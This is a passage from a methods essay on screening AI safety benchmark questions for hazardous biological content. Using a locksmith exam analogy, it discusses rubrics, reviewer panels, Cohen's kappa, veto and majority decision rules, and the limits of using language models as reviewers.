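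Another technique is to replace names and numbers with placeholders. Zhu and colleagues do this in their public descriptions of BioDisclose, using abstract labels for restricted agents, materials and operating values. Placeholders are a good way to show outsiders what kind of question a test contains, but they are less useful in the test itself, since nobody can recall the right setting for "Lock X". They can work if the question describes Lock X's relevant properties and asks the model to reason from them, though the question then measures reasoning more than knowledge.

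Every rewrite has some drawback of this kind. A model may answer correctly about the principle behind a method but not about the setting, so the new question may be easier than the old one, and a test with many rewrites could overstate models' knowledge. Readers may also be able to guess from the new wording what the author took out. Reviewers therefore have to check the rewritten question again for quality and sensitivity, and the team has to keep the original out of any public editing history.

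A question is not worth rewriting if the dangerous part is the mere idea that something is possible, because any version that still tests that idea will reveal it.

### A one-page rubric

The locksmiths' guild could put its whole standard in a one-page rubric. The reviewer fills in a row for each criterion, then reaches a verdict. Here the guild applies the rubric to three of its exam questions.

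| What the reviewer records | Question A: why do locks with more moving parts tend to be harder to force? | Question B: which tool setting suits one minor step of the silent method? | Question C: what is the decisive step of the silent method on a common front-door lock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst realistic outcome | Negligible | Burglaries | Many burglaries |
| Level of detail | Conceptual | Detailed, but not critical | Detailed and critical |
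| Where the answer is now | Every textbook | Trade manuals | Scattered posts that contradict one another |
| Added help for a novice | None | Little without the other steps | Large |
| Added help for an expert | None | None | Some |
| On the list of restricted tools | No | Yes | No |
| Any danger not covered above | None | None | None |
| Verdict | Publish | Rewrite and review again | Exclude |

The guild publishes a question if it goes no further than concepts and the reviewer has found no unlisted danger. It also publishes a more detailed question if a beginner could easily find the answer and recognise it as correct. It excludes a question that reveals a critical detail, could lead to serious harm and gives real help to a novice or an expert. Questions in between are borderline.

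The list entry for Question B is only a reason for the reviewer to look more closely. The reviewer does not add up points, because Question B would then gain points for mentioning a restricted tool and Question C would lose points for not mentioning one, even though Question C is much more dangerous.

On closer inspection, Question B gives a real setting for a real method, but a burglar who knew it would still lack the critical step. The author could ask what the setting controls, which any trained locksmith can explain, without giving its value. If the new answer options still narrow the value down, the guild excludes the question.

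## Choosing reviewers and measuring their agreement

Even a good rubric depends on the reviewers who fill it in. They have to know the literature to record where an answer can be found, and they have to know where novices usually fail so they can judge how much the answer would help a novice.

### Who should be on the panel

Reviewers should know the subfield, because knowing the general subject is often not enough. A specialist in bacteria, for example, may not know which steps in growing a virus are difficult, and so may not realise that an ordinary-looking number in a question is one that most people get wrong. Before recruiting anyone, a project can sort its questions by subfield and count the qualified people available for each group. If only one person can judge a group of questions, a second reviewer from a neighbouring field adds little check.

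Reviewers also need to understand misuse, which scientific training often leaves out. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) lists several scientific and medical bodies that think practising scientists need more education about the potential dangers of their work. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, has a mixed membership for this reason. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, its 25 voting members cover microbiology, public health and veterinary medicine, as well as national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Most test developers couldn't assemble a board like that, but they could pair a virologist with someone who has studied how past attackers worked, as long as both can follow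 the science in the question.

A panel of only misuse specialists might be too strict. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked experienced risk reviewers and students whether synthetic biologists are too careless or too cautious. None of the experienced reviewers answered "too cautious", compared with 29% of the students. The reviewers may well be right, but a panel of only such people would probably flag more safe questions than one that included working laboratory scientists.

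A question's author and reviewers should all have different employers. Colleagues may share blind spots, and a junior one may hesitate to contradict a senior one. The American Society for Microbiology's *Editor Checklist* for its journals similarly asks editors to consider whether any author of a paper works at their institution, since this can look like a conflict of interest even if the editor and author have never met. A project may also have to leave out some foreign experts for legal reasons.

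Nobody should review a question they wrote, because they have already judged it safe enough to write. This rule can be hard to follow in a small field, where the people best qualified to review questions are often the ones the project hired to write them. For BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues credit seven researchers at one organisation, SecureBio, with writing, reviewing, editing and approving the prompts. They report that every prompt had an independent review, so presumably nobody approved their own, but many of the writers and reviewers were colleagues. One solution is for two organisations to each write half the questions and review the other's half.

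### Keeping verdicts independent

A second verdict adds information only if the reviewer hasn't simply followed the first. The locksmiths' guild could give every reviewer the same rubric and questions, but shuffle the questions separately for each person so that tiredness doesn't affect the same ones every time. It would remove the authors' names and any earlier flags from the questions. Each reviewer would record a verdict and a short reason, and the guild would store both before anyone discussed them.

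Discussion is still useful after the reviewers have given their verdicts. If one locksmith flagged a question because the answer seemed obscure, and another passed it because the answer is in a textbook, they can check the textbook. The recorded reasons show which disagreements can be settled this way. The guild should keep the original verdicts even when people change their minds, because agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of how well the reviewers would agree on their own.

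Zhu and colleagues followed most of these steps when they checked BioDisclose's automated grading. Two people separately graded 250 answers from AI models. Neither saw the automated grade or the other person's decision, and they discussed their disagreements only after both had finished.

The guild can easily hide earlier flags by leaving the flagged questions in the pile unmarked. It can then see how many of them the new reviewers also flag, which directly tests whether a second reading catches what the first one caught. The WMDP team excluded flagged questions immediately, which ruled out this test but also meant that fewer people read the questions most likely to be dangerous.

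Every additional reviewer is another person who could leak the material and another computer that someone could break into. If two locksmiths each read all 200 questions, either one could leak the whole exam. If the guild instead divides the questions equally among four subfields and assigns two specialists to each, eight people each see only 50 questions. The second arrangement matches reviewers to subjects better and limits how much a single leak can expose, but involving more people makes it more likely that some questions leak.

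In either case, reviewers can read the drafts on a system the project controls, without downloading or emailing them. They should not paste a draft into a public chatbot to check a fact, because that sends the question to another company.

### Two documented review processes

Marshall and colleagues put BioTIER's prompts through three rounds of expert review and included a prompt only if the reviewers reached consensus. When they later found gaps in the coverage, they commissioned more prompts and put them through the same review. They concede that classifying the prompts still "involves subjective judgment around risk thresholds" and that some borderline cases may remain.

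Requiring consensus produces a cleaner set but hides how much the reviewers disagreed, because every prompt in the finished set has unanimous support whether the experts argued about five prompts or two hundred. BioTIER's reviewers were also deciding whether a prompt belonged in the benchmark, and SecureBio gives the prompts only to organisations that request access. A prompt can be a good example of what an AI model should refuse and still be unsuitable for a public dataset.

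For BioDisclose, one author drafted each scenario, and a second reviewer checked whether it was plausible, unambiguous, in the right category and different from the others. The team resolved disagreements through adjudication, a final ruling on disputed points. These checks mostly concerned quality. To handle sensitive content, Zhu and colleagues relied more on placeholders and on limiting access to the full text.

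A test team could adopt the adjudication step to settle disputes about facts. It is less suitable for disputes about how much risk to accept, because the adjudicator's own risk tolerance would decide the outcome.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of questions on which two reviewers gave the same verdict. It can be very misleading when sensitive questions are rare. Suppose two locksmiths each flag 5 of the guild's 200 questions, with no overlap. They disagree about 10 questions and agree about the other 190, so their raw agreement is 95%, even though they didn't agree that any question was sensitive.

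Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Researchers often describe values above about 0.6 as "substantial" agreement.

Chance agreement is how often the two locksmiths would agree if each flagged 2.5% of the questions at random. They would both flag a given question 0.0625% of the time (0.025 × 0.025) and both pass it 95.0625% of the time (0.975 × 0.975), so chance agreement is 95.125%. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.95125) ÷ (1 − 0.95125), or about −0.03.

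The table compares this pair with two others that have the same raw agreement.

| Questions each locksmith flags (of 200) | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 95% | 95.1% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 5 | 95% | 90.5% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 95 | 95% | 50% | 0.90 |

When flags are rare, a single question can change kappa a great deal. If the first pair had flagged one question in common, with everything else the same, their kappa would have risen from −0.03 to 0.18. Kappa also can't show whether the reviewers are right, since two people who overlook the same hazards can agree perfectly.

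A project can let readers check its kappa without revealing what the questions say, and it should do so by publishing the number of questions flagged by both reviewers, only the first, only the second, and neither.

The two people who graded BioDisclose's answers reached a very high kappa of 0.932, but they had advantages that reviewers of a test would usually lack. Zhu and colleagues gave them definitions of the five critical details for each scenario, and chose the 250 answers to cover all four disclosure levels rather than match the natural mix, in which complete procedures were rare. The same two people might well have a lower kappa on a test where most questions are harmless. Their result still shows that people can consistently grade how detailed a text is when they have a clear scale and know which details matter.

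### How far experts agree about danger

Experts find it much harder to agree on how dangerous something is. Greene and colleagues did one of the few direct studies of this, using four student projects from iGEM, an annual synthetic biology competition. One project involved engineering bacteria to produce the drug psilocybin, and another using insects to spread viruses that protect crops from bacteria. The reviewers judged whether each project was "dual-use research of concern", the US government's term for research that others could misuse, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm.

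Between 8 and 11 experienced reviewers assessed each project. They read a packet of four to eight pages, worked through the same questions about benefits and harms, and studied the official definition before rating the risk from 1 to 5. For some projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. They also disagreed substantially about what the students should do to manage the risk.

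The same experts estimated what percentage of current synthetic biology could be research of concern, again with the definition in front of them. Their answers ranged from 3% to 100% and averaged about 46%, close to the students' 48%, but they varied more than the students' answers did. Evidently, neither experience nor a definition brings people to a common threshold.

These results probably exaggerate the disagreement a test team would see across a whole dataset. Greene and colleagues chose four projects that raised enough concern to deserve a review, and none involved an agent or type of experiment on the official lists. Most questions in a typical test would be easier to judge. A question also reveals far less than a research project, so reviewers have less to speculate about. But the study is a good guide to borderline questions, which are the ones reviewers will argue about. Greene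 and colleagues warn that small panels at different institutions may apply different standards to similar projects, and two-person panels within a single test could have the same problem.

Experts seem to agree better when they judge a specific piece of text. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, had three specialists in chemical and biological safety score 100 items, half from tests of models' defences and half potentially harmful responses. The specialists didn't know which model had produced an item or how an automated judge had scored it. Their kappa was 0.71 on the defence items and 0.68 on the potentially harmful responses.

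The specialists' scores were closer together than their verdicts, perhaps because a small difference in score can move an item across a threshold. They also used the scale differently. On the defence items, two specialists averaged about 62 out of 100, while the third averaged 51. A test team's reviewers could likewise rank the questions in almost the same order but set different thresholds. The team can reduce this problem by having everyone judge a few practice questions and compare thresholds before the review begins.

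### The votes on bird flu research

The best-known disagreement among experts about publishing dangerous biology concerns H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. In December the NSABB voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board would accept publication only if the papers left out the details others would need to repeat the experiments.

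The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to communicate Fouchier's results after further revision. By then the members had new data, clarifications from the researchers and a classified security briefing, so their change of mind doesn't show inconsistency.

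The split over Fouchier's paper is more revealing, because all 18 members had the same manuscript. The majority found the data in the revised papers "not immediately enabling", meaning that nobody could soon use them to do harm, while the minority found Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling". Much of the dispute was about what the experiments had shown. The majority did not think the mutations had produced a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, but the minority thought they apparently had. They also disagreed about how soon the results would help public health officials track the virus.

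The second vote may have been about practicality as well as danger. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board also changed course because it couldn't make redaction work. There was no good international system for sending the withheld details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. A test team can keep these issues apart by asking reviewers only whether a question is sensitive under the team's standard, and deciding separately what to do with the sensitive ones.

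The 12-to-6 split shows how much can depend on the choice of reviewers. Two members picked at random from those 18 would have disagreed 47% of the time. They would both have favoured publication 43% of the time, and both opposed it 10% of the time. But we can't use the votes to estimate how often reviewers would disagree about test questions. The board spent two days on two long manuscripts and could question the researchers, whereas someone reviewing a test might spend a few minutes on each question. The members also voted after discussion, which may have brought their views closer together.

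### What journals flag

Journals have screened far more material than the NSABB has, and they rarely flag any of it. Rappert reports that the journals of the American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for additional biosecurity review after they adopted a screening policy in 2003. Between 2005 and 2008, the Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions (about 0.04%) as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason. By comparison, the WMDP team removed roughly 7% of its biology questions.

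The difference of nearly 200 times doesn't mean that the WMDP reviewers were too strict, because WMDP aimed for questions close to dangerous knowledge, while most biology papers have nothing to do with weapons. Journals also set a different standard. Their 2003 guidelines concerned papers whose potential harm outweighed their potential benefit to society, and a paper with a major discovery has a much larger potential benefit than one test question.

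Low counts also don't prove that the journals caught everything. Rappert notes that the United States increased its spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars after 2001, much of it on the kind of work most likely to cause concern, yet reviewers continued to flag very little. He suggests this is partly because of how reviewers identify, describe and weigh security risks. Not every journal looked for such risks systematically, either. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that only a minority of life science journals have written policies for assessing dual-use risks.

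The microbiology society has one of the more thorough processes. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how software searches each manuscript for worrying words and regulated agents, while people separately assess it against a set of questions. Flagged manuscripts go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. The society has never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns, although it has published some with accompanying editorials.

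The committee carries out a confirmation review, so its experienced members can't catch a hazard that the earlier stages missed. This is a reasonable way to handle thousands of manuscripts with few specialists, but specialists can read every question in a test of a few hundred.

### Language models as reviewers

AI models could read every question at little cost, and some teams already use them for this. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extended WMDP with 100 safe questions on biology and 100 on cybersecurity, to test whether unlearning damages harmless knowledge close to the hazardous kind. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma-4-31B-IT then judged whether each one was correct, required professional knowledge and avoided giving practical help to an attacker.

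A human expert also checked the cybersecurity questions. For biology, Diamant and colleagues relied on the models alone "due to the domain's complexity", which meant that human review would have taken highly specialised experts a lot of time. The WMDP team did the opposite, giving additional human review to biology but not to cybersecurity. A subject's complexity also makes a model's mistakes harder for non-experts to notice.

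One expert's approval of cybersecurity questions doesn't show that the models can recognise a dangerous detail in virology, although Diamant and colleagues argue that this human check supports the whole method. They also argue that GPT-5.2's built-in safeguards make it unlikely to write a hazardous question. This is not very reassuring about biology, because Marshall and colleagues place GPT-5.2 in a group of models that refused between 65% and 80% of the biology requests that a model should refuse. GPT-5.2 also judged its own questions, which a human author shouldn't do.

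The judges may also have been too quick to agree that the questions required professional knowledge. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, answered all 100 biology questions correctly before any unlearning, compared with only 69% of WMDP's biology questions. Either the new questions were easier than the judges thought or their wording gave the answers away. The human expert may have made the same mistake, since the model also scored 97% on the cybersecurity questions.

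Few studies have yet compared models directly with experts on dangerous material. In *FUSE*, the automated judge understated the danger most on the defence items that the specialists considered most unsafe. On the harmful responses, however, it came closest to the specialists on the most harmful content. A team therefore couldn't correct such a judge by adding the same number of points to every score. *FUSE* also notes that the experts' agreement with one another limits how closely any judge can match their consensus.

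A model may also refuse to assess sensitive content, so Zhu and colleagues, who tried a safety-trained model as a judge, didn't use its grades as a reference. Their main grader, a program with fixed rules, found 91% of the answers that people had graded as detailed or worse. Missing 9% is acceptable for comparing AI models but would be a serious weakness if the program were the only safeguard before publication.

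The closest work to question screening is *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), in which five models sorted 3,133 prompts into requests for working malicious code and requests for security knowledge. Every pair of models had a kappa in the "substantial" range. But each kappa covers only the prompts to which both models gave a valid label, which left out 616 prompts, about a fifth, for one pair. If those were the harder cases, the kappas overstate the models' agreement.

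Two models can also agree closely with each other but not with a third. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) compared three models as judges of safety. In one scenario, the two large general-purpose models had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, but a smaller model built to detect unsafe content had a kappa of only 0.24 with one of them and 0.28 with the other. The kappas alone don't show whether the large models or the smaller one judged safety better.

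Performance can vary just as much between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with symptoms of psychosis, three models agreed with a consensus of human raters at overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75, but kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The study covered mental health rather than weapons, but a test team should expect similar variation across the criteria in its rubric. For example, a model might be reliable at spotting a listed agent but poor at judging how much a detail would help a novice.

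For now, a model is more useful as an additional reader than as a replacement for an expert. Experts can easily recheck a question that they passed and the model flagged, but they still need to read the questions that the model passes. The team should first test the model on questions that experts have already judged, separately for each subject, and publish the same four counts that it would publish for two people. It can also run the model on its own computers, as *Latent Safety Probes* did with its three judges, so that no outside company receives the drafts.

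## Turning several verdicts into one decision

Reviewers who read the same questions separately will sometimes disagree, so a project needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Under a veto rule, one flag is enough to exclude a question. Under a majority rule, more than half of the reviewers must flag it, and under unanimity all of them must. In the example below, a team using the same three reviewers' verdicts would remove 185 questions under a veto rule but only 26 under unanimity.

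### Error rates under each rule

Suppose the locksmiths' guild expands its exam to 1,000 questions, of which 50 are sensitive. Each locksmith flags 80% of the sensitive questions (the detection rate, *s*) and 5% of the safe ones (the false-flag rate, *f*). These figures are invented. Assume for now that the locksmiths make their mistakes independently, so when one misses a sensitive question, the next is no more or less likely to miss it.

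On average, a single locksmith misses 10 of the 50 hazards and wrongly flags 47.5 of the 950 safe questions.

Under a veto, a hazard gets through only if every reviewer misses it. Each reviewer misses it with probability 1 − s, and their mistakes are independent, so all *k* reviewers miss it with probability (1 − s)^k. A safe question survives only if every reviewer passes it, so the guild loses it with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. With three locksmiths, the guild misses 0.4 hazards and loses about 135 safe questions on average.

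If the guild instead requires a unanimous vote to remove a question, it misses a hazard whenever at least one reviewer fails to flag it, with probability 1 − s^k. It loses a safe question only if every reviewer flags it, with probability f^k. Three locksmiths would miss 24.4 hazards, almost half of them, and lose about 0.1 safe questions.

A majority vote catches a hazard only if more than half of the reviewers flag it. The probability that exactly *j* of *k* reviewers flag a hazard is C(k, j) × s^j × (1 − s)^(k − j), where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *k*. If *k* is odd, summing this from j = 0 to j = (k − 1)/2 gives the chance of missing the hazard. For three reviewers this is (1 − s)^3 + 3s(1 − s)^2, or 10.4%, so the guild misses 5.2 hazards. The chance of losing a safe question is 3f^2(1 − f) + f^3, or about 0.7%, so the guild loses about 7 safe questions.

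Suppose that in a confirmation review, two more locksmiths read each question the first has flagged, and a flag stands if at least one of them supports it. The guild then excludes a hazard with probability s × [1 − (1 − s)^2], or 76.8%, and misses 11.6 hazards on average. It excludes a safe question with probability f × [1 − (1 − f)^2], or about 0.5%, and so loses about 5 safe questions.

| Invented exam (50 sensitive questions, 950 safe) | Missed hazards | False exclusions | Readings if nobody stops early | Readings if reviewers stop once the result is settled |
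|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 47.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Veto, three reviewers | 0.4 | 135.5 | 3,000 | 2,772 |
| Majority of three | 5.2 | 6.9 | 3,000 | 2,106 |
| Unanimity of three | 24.4 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 1,122 |
| Confirmation review | 11.6 | 4.6 | 1,175 | 1,141 |

The last column shows that a majority rule requires fewer than three reviews per question on average. Two locksmiths read everything, and the third reads only the 106 questions on which they disagree. Stopping early saves much less reading under a veto, because most questions never receive a flag and so everyone has to read them. Under any rule, stopping early also means the team doesn't learn how the remaining reviewers would have voted.

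Confirmation review removes nine-tenths of the single reader's false exclusions for about 140 more readings, but it misses slightly more hazards than the single reader. A majority of three catches another 6.4 hazards, all questions that the first locksmith passed and the other two flagged. Each additional hazard caught takes about 150 extra readings. A test developer short of specialists might reasonably decide that this is too many for locks, but it seems worthwhile for virology.

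### What a lone flag is worth

With three reviewers, a veto rule and a majority rule give different results only for questions that exactly one reviewer flags. To choose between the rules, the guild needs to know how often such questions are really sensitive.

| Flags from three locksmiths | Sensitive questions | Safe questions | Chance that a question is sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 814.5 | 0.05% |
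| One | 4.8 | 128.6 | 3.6% |
| Two | 19.2 | 6.8 | 74% |
| Three | 25.6 | 0.1 | 99.5% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which combines how common hazards are with how the reviewers voted. For a question with *m* flags from *k* reviewers:

odds that it is sensitive = (sensitive questions ÷ safe questions) × (s ÷ f)^m × [(1 − s) ÷ (1 − f)]^(k − m)

Before anyone reads a question, the odds that it is sensitive are 1 to 19. Each flag multiplies those odds by 16, and each pass cuts them by almost four-fifths. If one locksmith flags a question and two pass it, the odds are about 1 to 27, so it is less likely to be sensitive than a question picked at random.

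A veto excludes a question even when most reviewers would keep it. Switching from a majority vote to a veto keeps 4.8 more hazards out of the guild's exam but also excludes 128.6 more safe questions, or about 27 for each hazard. The switch is worthwhile only if publishing a hazard is at least about 27 times as bad as losing a safe question.

A threshold of 27 makes a veto easy to defend for questions about the most dangerous biology, but rather hard to defend for minor ones, such as a question about a padlock trick. If a lost question costs only its replacement, about $54 at WMDP's prices, a veto is worthwhile when publishing a hazard would do more than about $1,500 of expected harm. A one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster is $10,000 of expected harm. But most sensitive questions reveal information much less dangerous than that, and some safe questions near the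 boundary would be hard to replace at any price.

Requiring a unanimous vote to remove a question is much harder to justify. This rule leaves questions with two flags in the public dataset, and about three-quarters of those are sensitive. It therefore makes sense only if publishing a sensitive question is at most about a third as bad as removing a harmless one.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a majority vote makes the fewest mistakes when the two answers are equally likely. Safe questions outnumber sensitive ones by 19 to 1 in the guild's exam, yet a majority vote still makes the fewest mistakes of the five designs, about 12. However, this total counts a published hazard and a lost question as equally bad.

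The threshold also depends on the share of questions that are sensitive. If the question writers had been more careful and only 10 of the 1,000 questions were sensitive, about 1 in 141 lone flags would be correct and the threshold would rise to 140. With 100 sensitive questions, it would fall to about 13. More careful writing therefore weakens the case for a veto, because a larger share of lone flags are mistakes.

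Each reviewer added to a veto panel is harder to justify than the last. A second locksmith catches 8 more hazards but removes 45 more safe questions, or about 6 per hazard. That ratio rises to 27 with a third locksmith and would reach 127 with a fourth. All of them wrongly flag safe questions at the same rate, but each new one has fewer hazards left to catch.

Breast cancer screening data show how much an extra flagger can contribute. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each read by two radiologists, the second of whom didn't know the first one's verdict. The first radiologists recalled 2,928 women for more tests, and 21% of them had cancer. The second radiologists added 612 women, of whom 82, or 13%, had cancer. Double reading therefore found 13% more cancers, with about 6.5 additional false alarms for each extra cancer found.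 Many people would accept that trade-off in cancer screening, where further tests show doctors whether they were right, but a test team that excludes a question usually never finds out whether it was right.

### The unilateralist's curse

A veto gives the decision to whichever reviewer is most worried about a question. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the opposite situation, in which the most optimistic person decides. In one of its examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

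In this model, *N* people each estimate the value of an action, and each acts if the estimate is positive. Everyone wants what is best for all, and the errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that someone takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an action whose true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, *p* is about 16%, so with only four people the chance that someone acts is about half. The group can therefore act too often even if nobody in it is biased or selfish.

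The same formula, with *f* in place of *p*, gives the chance that a veto panel rejects a safe question. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies when any one person can block an action, except that the group then acts too seldom rather than too often. Under a veto, publication depends on the panel's highest estimate of danger, which tends to be too high even if each reviewer is right on average.

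Under a veto, one strict reviewer can therefore remove many safe questions. If the third locksmith flags 20% of safe questions instead of 5%, a veto removes 264 safe questions instead of 135. A majority vote removes about 20 instead of 7, because a second locksmith has to flag the same question. In the original model, too, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result, since it follows the middle estimate and ignores the extremes.

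Reviewers could also correct for the curse themselves. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that where many people can block a project, each should raise their estimate of its benefit. A reviewer with a veto would ask whether they would still exclude a question if they knew everyone else had passed it, since the veto changes the outcome only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far people should hold back under one set of assumptions. By symmetry, under those assumptions, a reviewer on a panel of four should block a question only if it looks worse than the break-even point by at least one standard deviation of error.

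It is probably better for the team to make this correction once, in its rule, than to ask each reviewer to make it privately. Reviewers who guess at one another's votes no longer report what they think of the question, and their flags become hard to compare. If the team requires two flags and the reviewers also hold back, the team corrects twice for the same problem and misses hazards. The formulas above assume that *s* and *f* stay the same whatever the rule, but reviewers may vote differently once they know the rule. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) cites a well-known result that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a large jury more likely to convict an innocent person. A juror whose vote matters only if all the others want to convict may take their agreement as evidence of guilt. A reviewer who knows that exclusion needs three flags might likewise flag more freely.

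The curse is a weaker objection to a veto on test questions than it first appears. A team can restore an excluded question later, and Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder for actions people can undo. A team that chooses a veto because it thinks a hazard is more than 27 times as bad as a lost question also expects to lose many safe questions, so losing them doesn't show that the rule has failed. The original curse may even be a reason to use a veto, because if several teams could write a question about the same dangerous detail and each decides alone, the least cautious will publish it.

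Other critics doubt that lone dissenters are usually wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that people who defied the majority brought about much of human progress, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history on balance. The post accepts that caution is warranted in areas such as weapons technology. Its point about dissenters still matters for a review panel, because the lone flag may come from the only person who understands the question.

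Suppose one of the three locksmiths specialises in safes and detects 95% of the hazards in questions about them, while the other two detect only half. All three still flag 5% of safe questions. If only the specialist flags a question, the chance that it is sensitive is 22% instead of 3.6%, and the threshold for excluding it falls from 27 to less than 4. A rule that only counts flags would give the specialist's flag no extra weight.

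### When reviewers share a blind spot

So far, we have assumed that each additional reviewer has an independent chance of catching a hazard. But reviewers have often read the same textbooks and learned from the same accidents, so they may miss the same hazards even when they work separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret, without influencing one another, can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and methods.

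Suppose that every locksmith misses the same 5 of the guild's 50 hazards, perhaps because the trade catalogue lists a lock as withdrawn from sale when thousands of front doors still have it. Suppose also that each locksmith catches 89% of the other 45, which keeps their overall detection rate at 80%. Each locksmith still misses 10 hazards, so their individual records are unchanged. But a three-person veto now misses 5.1 hazards instead of 0.4, and a ten-person veto misses 5.0. Adding the third locksmith now catches only about 0.5 more hazards instead of 1.6, while still removing as many safe questions as before.

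Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, prove a general version of this for majority votes. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, adding jurors will not help, because they will all see the same hair. The jury's chance of reaching the right verdict can't exceed the chance that the evidence points to that verdict, no matter how many jurors there are. A veto panel could do better only by luck. With enough reviewers, someone would eventually flag the withdrawn lock by mistake, but by then the panel would have flagged most of the safe questions too.

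The guild would miss about 0.05 fewer hazards if it added a fourth locksmith with the same training. It would miss 2.5 fewer if it instead added someone who recognised half of the hazards that the locksmiths can't, such as an insurance investigator who visits burgled houses, even if that person were a worse judge of ordinary questions.

Shared mistakes are especially common among AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

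effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Here *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. For the nine models it was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Ten people sampled from the same data were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the task. Even the guild's seemingly small blind spot produces a correlation of 0.44 between two locksmiths' errors on sensitive questions, so three locksmiths would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes.

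Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that a team can't detect this by looking for contradictions, because judges that consistently make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

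Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. In Kohli's panel, the two models in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more closely correlated among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models, which a team would want to use. So a team that adds three AI reviewers to a human panel shouldn't give them three votes.

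A majority vote can overrule a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. If any reviewer in a sensitivity review could veto a question, the team would act on correct minority warnings but also on every mistaken one, and could tell them apart only by looking at the questions again.

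Shared mistakes have one advantage under a veto, because a safe question that several reviewers wrongly flag is lost only once. The second radiologists in the mammography study added 530 false alarms to the first ones' 2,312. If they had recalled healthy women at the same rate and their mistakes had been independent, they would have added about 2,250. Either they recalled women much less readily or, more likely, both radiologists often found the same healthy tissue suspicious. A real veto panel would probably miss more than 0.4 hazards in the guild's exam and lose fewer than 135 safe questions.

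### Between a veto and a majority

The guild can exclude every question with two or three flags and send the 133 questions with only one flag to an adjudicator, who reads each question along with the reason for the flag. This adds only 133 readings. If the adjudicator is as accurate as the other locksmiths, the guild will miss 1.4 hazards and lose about 13 safe questions. A veto would be better only if a missed hazard were at least 127 times as bad as a lost question.

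That is probably too optimistic, because these questions have already divided the panel. If the adjudicator catches only half of the hazards among them and wrongly excludes a fifth of the safe ones, the guild will miss 2.8 hazards and lose about 33 safe questions. This is still a good result compared with losing 135, and the written reason may help the adjudicator see a danger that two reviewers overlooked.

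Hospitals similarly use discussion to reach one decision when mammogram readers disagree. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reviewed 815 such cases. After discussing them, the hospital recalled 312 women for further tests and spared the other 503. It found 40 cancers, in about 5% of the 815 cases.

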